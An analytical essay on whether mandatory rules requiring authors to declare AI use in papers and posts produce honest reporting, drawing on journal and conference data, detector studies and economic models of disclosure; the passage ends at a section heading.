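# Does Mandatory Disclosure of AI Use Produce Honest Reporting?

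## What AI disclosure rules require and how honesty can be measured

An AI disclosure rule requires people to say when artificial intelligence helped make something they submit, publish or sell. Scientific journals, courts, patent and copyright offices, cities and online platforms now have such rules in some form. These rules are a newer kind of disclosure mandate, which is any rule that requires people to state a fact about their own conduct or product. People usually comply by writing a declaration, which says that they used AI and sometimes how.

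A rule requiring authors to disclose AI use is very easy to follow but very hard to check. The *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), a scientific society that runs conferences and journals, require authors who used AI to produce new text for a conference abstract to disclose it in a sentence at the end. Writing that sentence takes seconds, but a reader who doesn't find one can't tell whether the authors worked alone or had a chatbot draft the abstract without disclosing it, and a reader who does find one has only the authors' word for how they used AI.

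### The five parts of a rule

Any disclosure mandate breaks into five parts. The AACR clause is a fair specimen, partly because it leaves two of them blank.

1. What triggers it. Here the trigger is the production of "new text or other material", so an author who had a model smooth existing sentences could reasonably think the clause does not apply. Many publishers draw that line on purpose. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, describes an emerging standard that exempts copy-editing, though some publishers want every use declared. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini to make disclosure mandatory only when the use is "intentional and substantial", and optional for things like brainstorming.
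2. Who must speak. The duty falls on the authors as a group, and a group statement need not identify who ran the tool.
3. To whom. The sentence sits in the abstract, so everyone who reads the abstract reads the admission. A rule can instead send the statement to an editor or official alone, which makes admitting AI use a good deal less costly.
4. Who checks. The clause names nobody.
5. What follows a false or missing statement. The clause names no penalty.

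A neighbouring clause makes all authors responsible for verifying the accuracy of the finished abstract, however they wrote it. This duty is different from disclosing AI use. When a rule asks people to sign a statement that they have verified the content, they are giving a certification of checking, which applies whether or not AI produced the content.

### True statements and useful ones

A declaration is truthful if it matches what happened. It is useful if it gives the recipient a fact that bears on their decision, a property lawyers call materiality. A declaration can easily be truthful without being useful. Mirończuk gives the example "I used model X to suggest citations", which can be true and still leave a reader unable to tell whether the author read the cited works or trusted the list.

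*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how people credit AI in social media posts, describes worse cases. One creator selected "audio cleanup" as the AI technique for three posts that contained only images. The researchers do not call this deception, and it may have been carelessness. They also imagine an uploader who discloses a minor object removal but not that AI generated the entire picture. The uploader gains credibility from this true but incomplete disclosure.

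Silence and boilerplate are two recurring failures in AI disclosure. Silence can mean that the author used no AI, used it in an exempt way, had never heard of the rule, or hid the use. Boilerplate is standard wording that satisfies a rule but gives no details specific to the work. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reproduces one statement that appears word for word in 95 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The statement might be accurate in all 95, but readers can't tell, and they learn nothing from it about any individual paper.

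Over-disclosure is reporting so much, or so indiscriminately, that readers miss the important facts. A rule with a very low trigger encourages it. If authors must list every spell-checker and search tool, readers can easily overlook the entry for the model that drafted the results section. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a related case, in which a salesman has several facts about a product but the buyer can take in only some of them, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones, up to the buyer's limit. In AI disclosure, the favourable facts are the harmless uses, such as spell-checking.

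### Disclosure rate and compliance rate

The disclosure rate is the share of all items that carry a declaration. The compliance rate is the share of items that should carry one and do. If AI helped with 20 of 100 papers and 5 of those 20 carry a declaration, the disclosure rate is 5% and the compliance rate is 25%. With the same 5 declarations, compliance would be 100% if AI had helped with only those 5 papers, and about 6% if it had helped with 80. A low disclosure rate therefore reveals little about compliance without an estimate of actual AI use. Real figures can resemble this example. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports AACR's finding that 23% of abstracts in manuscripts sent to its journals in 2024 probably contained AI text, while under 25% of authors disclosed their use.

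The denominator of the compliance rate should count only papers that owed a declaration. If 8 of the 20 papers in the invented example used AI only for exempt grammar polishing, the other 12 owed one. If all 5 declarations come from those 12, compliance is 5 in 12, or 42%. If 4 of the 5 come from exempt papers, compliance is 1 in 12, or 8%. The second case is plausible because, in a small sample of real declarations that Gray cites, about 80% of authors reported proofreading and editing, and only about 3.5% reported generating text.

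Gray estimates actual AI use by counting marker words in papers. One of them, "additionally", appeared in 13.8% of papers in 2016, and its frequency never grew by more than 9% in a year through 2022. It then grew by 20% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Gray projects the fastest growth from the years before chatbots forward to 2024 and attributes the surplus of papers above that projection to the probable use of language models. The frequency of the control words "red", "blue" and "yellow" barely changed. The surplus ranged from 2.4% to 12.2% of all 2024 papers, depending on the set of marker words, and Gray settles on a figure above 10%.

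That is a reasonable estimate for the whole literature, but it can't be applied to a single paper, because some people write "crucial" without AI and light AI editing leaves the same traces as having AI draft the whole text. The markers also become less reliable over time. When researchers publicised several of them in the spring of 2024, authors stopped using those words, while the use of lesser-known markers kept rising.

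An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage, so it can check individual papers but may miss other uses of AI. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, ran a strict detector over economics working papers and compared the results with the authors' own declarations. Only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use, which looks like mass concealment, but the detector also flagged only about one in seven of the papers that did disclose it. Most of the declarations concerned coding, data work or analysis, which leave no mark on the prose of an introduction, so the flags are a poor measure of total AI use.

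The remaining options are to ask people or to watch them. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, did both with workers on Prolific, which pays people to take part in research studies. When asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. Other workers took part in a list experiment, in which people report how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. The researchers included the statement about AI use in only some of the lists and compared the average counts, which gave an estimate of 14%, not significantly different from the 11% who admitted it directly. They also examined ChatGPT histories donated by 408 other workers, all of whom used ChatGPT weekly, and found that 68% had used it on a study at least once.

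The two figures come from different samples, so the gap between them does not measure lying. But about 63% of the surveyed workers reported using ChatGPT weekly, and if 68% of those had used it on a study, the true figure for the survey would be over 40%. Forgetting may explain some of the difference. In the same chat histories, AI assistance appeared in 1% of submissions, because most of the workers who had used it did so rarely. One dataset can therefore support both the claim that "most people use AI and hide it" and the claim that "almost no work is affected", depending on whether the analyst counts people or items of work, and most disclosure rules apply to items.

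### What silence costs

Why would someone leave the sentence off? The simplest model treats it as a comparison of costs. Let D be the disclosure penalty, meaning the loss of trust, marks, sales or acceptance that follows an admission. Let p be the chance that someone catches an undeclared use, and S the sanction that follows. A person who weighs only costs stays silent when

D > p × S.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosing AI use does a person 2 units of harm (D) and being caught hiding it brings a sanction of 50 (S). Staying silent is then the better choice until the chance of detection (p) exceeds 2/50, or 4%. At a 1% chance, the expected sanction is 0.5, well below the harm from disclosing. At 10% it is 5, so the same person discloses. Doubling the sanction to 100 lowers the threshold to 2%, and so does halving D to 1. A rule-maker who has little chance of catching anyone may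 therefore achieve as much by making disclosure less harmful as by increasing the sanction. D seems to be above zero, since *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites an estimate that revealing AI help lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale.

The chance p must include the chance that someone acts on the violation. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions with a payment decision in studies whose instructions explicitly prohibited AI. The researchers running those studies approved and paid for all 60, so p × S appears to have been zero for those workers.

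Whoever sets S also has interests of their own. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) formally models the same comparison on a content platform that takes a commission on what creators earn. Creators who declare AI use are certain to have their work discounted by audiences. Creators who conceal it face a deeper discount if the platform's detector catches them, plus a penalty that the platform sets. When AI content is only modestly valuable, the platform's most profitable penalty is high enough that nobody conceals. As AI content improves, the most profitable penalty falls to a moderate level and then to zero, because punishing good content costs the platform money. The result is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it gives a reason to expect weak enforcement from bodies that profit from what they police.

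The model leaves out conscience, habit and ignorance of the rule. Conscience and habit make disclosure more likely. Ignorance makes it less likely whatever the sanction, because people can't respond to a threat they haven't heard of. If the model were complete, a rule without enforcement should produce almost no declarations, yet *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found them in 64% of ICLR submissions despite a lack of strict enforcement. Conscience may not be the reason, because D may be close to zero in a field where nearly everyone uses these tools.

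### Why silence does not give people away

An old argument in economics suggests that disclosure rules should matter little, because buyers will assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes of apples. A box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Sellers foresee this, so the one with 100 apples says so, then the one with 99 has to speak to avoid being taken for a seller with fewer, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom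 reached the same result that year using the example of a salesman whose buyer treats any withheld information with "extreme skepticism".

If the same argument applied to AI, authors who used none would say so, and readers would infer that anyone silent had used some. Light users would then disclose their use to avoid looking like heavy users. Eventually only the heaviest users would stay silent, and everybody would know it, so no mandate would be necessary.

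Grossman's argument fails at the first step here because it needs statements that a buyer can verify afterwards, such as the number of apples in a box or the weight of a diamond. An author who used no AI cannot prove it, and a heavy user can make the same claim just as easily. A clean detector result is weak evidence for the claim, since most of the papers in Fourie's sample that declared AI use got one too. Milgrom's model assumes that the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he explicitly left the case where the buyer cannot for others to explore. Wu and colleagues make a similar assumption, that creators whom the detector wrongly flags can clear themselves on appeal at no cost.

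The invented 100 papers show how much cover this gives. Five declare. Of the 95 silent ones, 15 used AI, so a reader who meets silence should put the chance of AI use at 15/95, about 16%. Before looking, it was 20%. Silence has turned out to be mildly good news. Fourie's model of the decision to disclose makes the consequence exact. For a paper with n authors, each author's net gain from declaring is

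b − (s/n)(1 − r),

where b is the personal cost of withholding the truth (conscience, or the expectations of an outlet), s is the stigma of being known as the person who used AI, and r is the probability that readers assign to AI use when a paper is silent. Under full unravelling r equals 1, the stigma term vanishes, and anyone with a trace of conscience declares. At r = 0.16 a solo author who declares takes on 84% of the stigma, and stays silent unless conscience outweighs that. A team of four shares it out at 21% each. The model therefore predicts that bigger teams declare more, and Fourie's data give that little support: comparing papers by the same economist, no team size differed significantly from solo work.

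*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* likens the result to the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad. Because disclosure benefits everyone but disadvantages those who disclose, the paper calls for it to be mandatory, standardized and verifiable. A rule-maker can make disclosure mandatory and standardized, but it can be verified only if there is evidence to check it against.

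Grossman's second case may be more useful here. Some qualities are too costly to verify, such as how well a factory built a car, but anyone can see whether the car breaks down, so a warranty against breakdown can stand in for a statement about quality. In a written document, the closest equivalent to a breakdown is an error that outsiders can find, such as a citation to a source that does not exist. If the author signed a statement that they had checked the document, the false citation is evidence against that statement, and nobody has to establish whether a chatbot invented the source. p then becomes the chance that a reader looks up the citation.

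## Scientific journals that require authors to declare AI use

Disclosure rules are easiest to study in journals, because anyone can search published papers for declarations. In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) and other bodies that advise editors issued guidance that an AI tool cannot be an author and that human authors must disclose when they use one. Most leading journals have since adopted some version of this guidance.

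*Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) examines the author instructions of 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals, as they stood in the spring of 2026. Of the 29 journals with an AI policy, 28 required a declaration and 22 explicitly barred AI from authorship. They differed more on where the declaration should go. Eleven wanted it in the methods section and four in a section of its own, while others asked for it in the cover letter, in several places, or without specifying a place. Fewer than half mentioned AI-generated references or AI data analysis, which can do far more damage to a paper than using AI to polish its sentences.

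The main difficulty is deciding what counts as AI use. *An update on AI in Academic Publishing* (Wong, 2026) summarises COPE's current advice, which is that authors generally don't need to disclose basic author-support tools but do need to disclose more substantive use. According to *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (Matsubara, 2026), many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar and spelling. A chatbot asked to check grammar will often rewrite the sentence too, so an honest author could reasonably decide either way about whether to disclose it.

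Editors also disagree about how much AI use requires a declaration. Wong's editorial includes a model declaration of substantial AI use, which describes help with grammar, style and readability. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) announced in November that two biomedical journals, the *JCI* and *JCI Insight*, now require an explicit AI statement in every published paper. Its own statement discloses that one author used Google searches, which provide AI overviews, on 2 October. If such searches must be declared, nearly every paper written in 2026 needs a declaration, and readers learn very little from finding one.

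### Retraction as the penalty

The third version of COPE's retraction guidelines, published on 4 September 2025, recommends retraction for any form of misrepresentation. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes the examples, which include "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" alongside fraud and identity theft. On paper, an article can therefore be retracted for omitting a statement about AI use.

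COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) describe retraction as a way to alert readers to articles whose findings they cannot rely on, and add that the aim is "not to punish the authors". Undeclared use of AI to polish the text does not make a sound paper's findings less reliable. An editor who discovers it could retract the paper on that ground but has little reason to, unless the AI use bears on whether the results are right.

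The editor also needs "clear evidence" to retract a paper, according to an unofficial flow chart in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. An ethics manager at a scientific society made the chart to turn COPE's guidance into steps. If the evidence is inconclusive, the editor can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers about an unresolved problem.

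A few journals go well beyond this. Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology requires anyone submitting a review article to confirm that they used no AI at all. *A bibliometric study of the most-cited research articles and reviews* states that if the editor learns otherwise after publication, "swift retraction will follow". Retraction is a very large S in the cost model, but it deters only authors who think someone might find out.

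### 76 declarations in 75,172 papers

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025), published in PNAS in February 2026, is the largest test of these rules so far. It covers 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields and 5,235,012 papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy that the researchers could identify, 27 prohibited AI, and 2 allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had previously had no policy.

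To estimate how much AI text the papers contained, He and Bu looked at the adjectives in their abstracts. The method treats a month's abstracts as a blend of two vocabularies:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency.

It then finds the AI share, α, that best fits all the adjectives together. For example, if a hypothetical adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts, 6% of AI abstracts and 2% of this month's abstracts, α is 0.2, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. In a batch of 1,000 abstracts, 20 would contain the word, 12 of them AI and 8 human, and another 188 AI abstracts would not contain it. The estimate for the batch can therefore be quite good even though nobody can tell which abstracts are AI.

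The AI share grew at about the same monthly rate in journals with and without a policy, and the difference was not statistically significant. He and Bu conclude that the policies failed to restrain AI use, but nearly all of the policies permit AI and ask authors to mention it, which gives nobody a reason to use less. The comparison group was also changing, since about half of the journals without a policy in January had one by October. And authors often write a paper before they know which journal will accept it. One would therefore expect similar growth whether or not the rules produced honest statements.

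Counting declarations is a better test. He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023, for statements that the authors had used AI in writing. They found 76, about 0.1% of the papers published since 2023. The rate rose from 0.01% in the first months of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

He and Bu then compare the two measures and report a ratio of about 40 to 1, meaning forty papers with statistical evidence of AI use for every one that disclosed it. The ratio divides an estimated share of AI-assisted papers, which must have been about 17%, by the disclosure rate of 0.43%. It doesn't identify individual papers that used AI or check whether each one declared it. The 17% also includes papers from journals that had no rule and papers whose authors only polished their English. If four in five of the AI-assisted papers used AI only for exempt polishing, 3.4%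 of papers needed a declaration, and the ratio falls to about 8 to 1. It rises again if most of the declarations came from exempt authors.

The 0.43% figure is also uncertain. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) searched a random sample of engineering articles, including subscription-only ones, and found AI declarations in 1.1% of those from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. The rate depended mostly on the publisher. Elsevier asks authors to place a separate AI declaration in the manuscript, and 7.0% of its 2025 articles had one, compared with 1.4% at Wiley and none at the American Chemical Society. He and Bu downloaded their texts from links that lead mostly to open-access versions, so Cokyasar thinks they probably missed many of Elsevier's. With 3.7% in place of 0.43%, the 40 to 1 ratio falls to about 5 to 1. This estimate is rough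 because it mixes different years and engineering papers may contain more AI text than average.

Wiley's guidelines also require disclosure. If authors at the two publishers use AI about equally, the five-fold gap comes from how the publishers ask, and authors answer more often when they have to fill in a heading than when the request is a paragraph in the instructions.

Two thirds of the 76 declarations came from journals with an AI policy, but 70% of all the journals had one. If the full texts came from the two groups in that same proportion, authors declared AI use about as often at journals without a policy. With only 76 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 77%, so the policies may have had a modest effect. But the figure does not support He and Bu's suggestion that policies may be moving some researchers towards declaration, and Mirończuk also points out that He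 and Bu's analysis does not establish it.

He and Bu acknowledge that they don't know when each journal adopted its policy, so a paper from 2023 may count as published under a rule that did not yet exist. They also acknowledge that their method cannot tell polishing from drafting, so they cannot test whether a rule that allows only polishing works. Wang raised the first point in PNAS, arguing that snapshots of policies cannot show that the policies failed. In *Reply to Wang*, He and Bu (2026) answered that their claim was about current policies taken together, which they said have brought neither restraint nor public transparency. They had not tried to estimate the effect of adopting a policy at each journal. They accepted that a search of published papers misses whatever authors disclose in submission systems and cover letters, and warned against using their method to accuse an author of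 misconduct.

### What authors answer on the submission form

Two medical publishers have counted authors' unpublished answers about AI use. BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024, and authors must also describe what they used AI for. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024. Of these, 1,431 (5.7%) included a declaration of AI use. Most of those authors (87%) had used it to improve their writing. Each additional author was associated with 1% lower odds of a declaration, which is slight evidence against Fourie's prediction that larger teams declare more.

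The JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's group of journals, has asked authors about AI use since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports that authors declared AI use in 2,257 of 82,829 manuscripts (2.7%) at 13 of the network's journals. The share rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. Half of the authors who declared AI use said they used it for language and editing, 11.8% for data analysis, and 8.2% to generate or draft content.

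These rates are many times He and Bu's 0.1%, but far below the 64% that *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* found at one machine learning conference. Part of the gap between forms and published papers seems to be real. At JAMA Network Open, 4.1% of submissions declared AI use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) searched the acknowledgements of 7,251 articles the journal published between January 2022 and March 2025, and found 15 that disclosed a language model's help with the writing. That is 0.2%, or roughly 0.4% if all 15 appeared in the second half of the period, after the journal added the question to its form. Some of the difference arises because the form covers every kind of AI use, while Wolfrath and colleagues counted only writing. But if about half of the 4.1% concerned language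 and editing, a five-fold gap remains. Either editors rejected more of the papers that declared AI use, or many declarations were left out of the published articles, in which case authors were honest with the journal but readers were not told.

All of these figures are far below the rates of AI use found in surveys of researchers. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers use AI in their research, and conclude that authors may be underreporting. Cokyasar cites two later surveys by publishers. In Wiley's, from August 2025, 84% of 2,430 researchers used AI tools in their work, up from 57% a year earlier. In Springer Nature's, from March 2026, nearly half of more than 10,000 researchers reported frequently using AI to gather information and edit.

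The surveys count people who use AI anywhere in their work, including for literature searches that no journal asks about, while the forms count manuscripts. The difference between 76 and 5.7 therefore does not measure concealment. The two counts can differ widely, as they did among the Prolific workers.

*The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 *Nature* survey that directly asked 5,000 researchers whether they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said they had, and another 47% said they had not but would be willing to. Most journals' rules would cover this use, since writing a section goes well beyond polishing. The 17% counts researchers who did this at least once and does not measure how many papers are involved.

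### What a detector can establish about one author

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used a commercial AI-text detector rather than relying on declarations. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, reports the results for 46,500 abstracts, along with methods sections and reviewers' comments, that ten AACR journals received from 2021 to 2024. Almost nobody had a chatbot before November 2022, so they used earlier abstracts to measure the detector's false-positive rate. It flagged 40 of 18,467, or 0.22%. In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts, or 23%, but only 10% of methods sections. At two of the journals it flagged around 30% of abstracts.

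Authors had to disclose AI use as a condition of submission. Price's figure of under 25% comes from a *Nature* news report, which does not make clear whether it is a share of all authors or only of those whose papers the detector flagged. The second reading fits better with other publishers' figures. A quarter of the 23% flagged is just under 6% of all manuscripts, close to BMJ Group's rate, while a quarter of all authors would be more than four times that rate. If the second reading is right, more than three quarters of the authors with flagged text did not disclose AI use.

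In late 2023 the AACR also banned reviewers from using generative AI. The study's abstract reports that detections in reviewers' comments then dropped "by >50% (from 46 to 34)", but a drop from 46 to 34 is 26%. Detections soon began rising again, and in 2024, with the ban in force all year, the detector flagged 4.8% of reviewers' comments. The JAMA Network's guidance to reviewers also restricts AI, and reviewers' declared use was below 1% at every journal in the network.

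When the AACR's detector flags an individual abstract, that is strong evidence that AI contributed to the text. At the earlier error rate, at most 26 of the 2,749 flagged abstracts from 2024 would be false alarms, about 1%. This assumes that people who write without AI still write as they did in 2022, which becomes less safe to assume as everyone reads more chatbot prose.

When the detector flagged a text, Evanko and Di Natale could not tell whether AI had written it from scratch or had only translated or edited it. This matters most for authors from countries where English is not the main language, whose papers the detector flagged more than twice as often. Bias in the detector can explain little of this difference, because it raised only 40 false alarms in the earlier period. A more likely reason is that these authors use AI to fix their English, which some journals exempt from disclosure.

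A negative result from an AI detector is even weaker evidence than a positive one. Wolfrath and colleagues' detector flagged 6 of the 15 papers in their sample whose authors disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing. The detector is designed to flag papers with more than 10% AI text, so the other 9 may have fallen below that threshold, or the detector may have missed them.

Error rates also vary widely between detectors. Wolfrath and colleagues used a different product, which flagged up to 2.2% of articles in the months before chatbots became popular. They report that it flagged 195 of the 7,251 articles, only 3.1% of which disclosed AI use. If the true error rate was 1%, about 70 of the 195 were false alarms, and those authors may have had nothing to disclose. Kelly and colleagues cite a more extreme study, which flagged 89.8% of 196 orthopaedic articles and found disclosure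 in 1.0%. They doubt that deliberate non-compliance alone explains so wide a gap, and name oversensitive detectors and ambiguous rules as other likely causes.

*Disclosure is not documentation*, a review of journal policies, cites comparative work that found AI detectors unsuitable as the sole basis for a misconduct decision. If a detector flags a manuscript, the editor can ask the author about it. But if the author replies that AI only tidied the English, no detector can disprove that, and the editor cannot meet COPE's standard of clear evidence.

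### What the declarations contain

When authors do declare, they usually give very little detail. Ans and colleagues read 2,046 empirical articles that medical education journals published in the first half of 2025 and found an AI statement in 51 of them, or 2.5%. In four of the 51, the authors stated that they had used no AI. The statements averaged 43 words, and the most common use was editing. Authors typically named a tool and used a verb such as "improve" or "enhance". One paper's authors reported using an AI writing assistant "to enhance this manuscript for methodology, clarity, and style". Clarity and style are ordinary editing, but it is unclear from this description what the tool did to the methodology.

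Only two statements ran past 100 words. One listed the authors' prompts, named the sections that ChatGPT had helped to draft, and stated that ChatGPT had done none of the statistical calculations. It was the most useful declaration in the sample, but also the most likely to count against its authors, because it disclosed far more AI use than the usual sentence does. Ans and colleagues call the common pattern "safe" disclosure and suspect that it is more performative than informative.

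Zhan and Moore (2026), in *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, are much more positive about the rules. They write that "most researchers comply", based on 10,000 preprints from the biology server bioRxiv. By their count, the share that disclosed any AI use rose from 54% in 2024 to 58% in 2025. But when they sort the same preprints by level of detail, 69.8% have no detectable disclosure, which leaves only about 30% that disclosed anything, so the two results can't both be right. Their software searched for the names of AI tools, so it may have counted papers that study ChatGPT as well as papers whose authors used it. Cokyasar counted these separately and found that more than twice as many engineering articles mention a language model as declare using one to help with the writing.

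Zhan and Moore found that 2.2% of the preprints named an AI tool and stated its purpose, which was their strictest category. Others have found similar rates. Zhan and Moore have no estimate of how many authors used AI, so they cannot know that most comply.

### Why authors leave the statement out

He and Bu attribute undeclared AI use partly to authors who don't know the rules or can't tell what they cover, and partly to a "cautious approach" by people who worry about how editors will react. Alex Glynn, who studies undeclared AI use at the University of Louisville, rejects that phrase in Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. Glynn compares the omission to hiding a conflict of interest and says, "I would describe it as a lie." That seems right for an author who had a chatbot write the discussion section and then ticked "no", but it is too harsh for one who accepted a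 word processor's suggestions. Glynn in effect concedes this by proposing that publishers drop vague exemptions such as "light editing".

Avi Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers in the use of AI and owns an editing company, lists reasons researchers don't disclose AI use in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. The first is fear that an editor or reviewer will hold the admission against them. Some authors don't notice that their writing software includes AI. Others confuse AI use with plagiarism and try to make it undetectable, and Staiman's company is seeing a surge of requests to remove the signs of AI from finished texts. Some know that publishers rarely check. Staiman is reporting what researchers told him, without counts, and he sells services to the same authors. Still, ignorance of the rules doesn't easily explain the requests to remove signs of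 AI, because those customers know what they used and are paying to hide it.

Journals have tried to make admitting AI use less risky for authors. Jackson and colleagues say there should be no "penalty" for it at their two journals, and Wong repeats COPE's assurance that disclosure is not meant to shame anyone. Authors cannot check whether these assurances hold, because a reviewer who dislikes AI can recommend rejection on other grounds.

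### The case for the policies

Defenders of the rules can fairly say that the evidence is early. BMJ Group's data begin in the same month as its mandate. He and Bu's last count of declarations covers early 2025. Papers take months to get from submission to print, so many authors in that count wrote when the rules were new or did not exist yet. He and Bu write that their results "do not necessarily imply that the policies are ineffective".

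Declarations are also rising at every publisher with figures for more than one year. It is harder to tell whether compliance is rising, because AI use rose too. At the JAMA Network, the share of manuscripts with a declaration grew 2.6-fold in twenty months. In the engineering abstracts Cokyasar studied, the excess of words typical of language models, relative to the level predicted from earlier years, almost tripled between 2023 and 2025. If medical authors took up AI at a similar pace, the increase at JAMA reflects greater AI use, and authors became no more likely to disclose it.

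Compliance looks better in engineering. From 2024 to 2025, the surplus of marker words grew by only about 15%, while the share of articles with a declaration more than tripled. Part of this improvement may not be real, because the best-known marker words are going out of fashion, which makes the surplus understate AI use. Even so, it is the best sign so far that compliance has improved anywhere. Four in five of the declarations come from the one publisher that asks for a separate statement.

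The last argument is that the rules give editors grounds to act. Under a disclosure rule, failing to declare AI use can itself count as misrepresentation, whereas without one an editor needs some other fault to justify a retraction. Undeclared use is still hard to prove. Wong's journal has software that checks for plagiarism but none designed to detect AI text, and relies on its reviewers to notice invented content and inaccurate references. An editor can prove in a few minutes that a reference does not exist, but an invented reference is a serious fault whether or not AI wrote it, so the disclosure rule adds least in the cases that are easiest to prove.

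## Two computer science conferences where many authors disclosed

Authors at two computer science conferences disclosed AI use far more often than journal authors did. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Arati Mohapatra and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science report that 12,577 of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 (64%) included a statement about AI. At EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, 1,290 of the 3,216 accepted papers (40%) included one. The disclosure rate under BMJ Group's compulsory question was 5.7%.

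### What each conference asked

ICLR gave authors two versions of its 2026 rule. In the author guide, ICLR asked for a separate section on AI use if a language model had played a "significant role" in the ideas or the writing, to the point where it could count as a contributor. The section could go in an appendix and did not count toward the page limit. In a policy post, the program chairs, who run the conference, instead required authors to disclose "any use", both in the paper and on the submission form. An author who used a chatbot only to fix grammar therefore had to disclose it under the post but not under the guide. In both places, ICLR threatened desk rejection, which means rejecting a paper without judging its scientific merits.

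EMNLP, one of the conferences run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), used a checklist. These conferences share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which asks on its submission form whether authors used AI assistants in their research, coding or writing. Those who did must identify the section of the paper that describes the use, describe it on the form, or justify leaving it out. The ACL's general policy is narrower. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) exempts spell-checkers, grammar tools and predictive keyboards, but asks authors to disclose AI-written passages about known ideas and any new research ideas that came from a model.

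The threat at EMNLP was also milder. Answering "no" to a checklist question is not grounds for rejection, though systematically failing to give section references or justifications is. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) adds that misleading answers can lead to desk rejection, and that EMNLP would publish the answers alongside accepted papers. When ACL introduced the AI question in 2023, it said the question was intended for "author reflection and establishment of research norms", not for automatic rejections.

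Neither rule is typical. Of the 65 leading computer science conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi examined, 35 had a disclosure policy, and 21 of those relied on the one written by the Association for Computing Machinery. That policy gives authors a sample sentence in which ChatGPT generated "text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." Authors who copy it follow the official example but tell readers almost nothing about how they used AI.

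### What the two percentages count

The 64% and the 40% measure different things. At ICLR, Mohapatra and Pruthi counted statements that the authors had used no AI. At EMNLP, they counted neither a "no" on the checklist nor a "yes" without a description. The ICLR figure covers every submission, while the EMNLP figure covers only papers that reviewers liked.

Denials of AI use probably add little to the ICLR figure of 64%. Editing appears in 96.5% of the ICLR disclosures, so if that is a share of all of them, at most 3.5% can be denials, and excluding those would lower the figure to no less than about 62%. The difference between a denial and a missing disclosure matters more at EMNLP. Most of the 60% without a disclosure presumably answered "no", since the form put the question to everyone. An EMNLP author who used a chatbot and answered "no" made a false statement, whereas a journal author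 who leaves out a declaration may never have seen the rule.

Neither figure is a compliance rate. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports a detector analysis in which 9% of ICLR papers were more than half AI text and 61% were mostly or entirely human-written. Nine per cent is about 1,760 papers, while 6,948 papers had no statement. The disclosure rate could therefore be 64% whether all of the heaviest users disclosed or none did. Measuring compliance would require matching each paper's detector result with its disclosure statement.

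### What readers expected and what authors wrote

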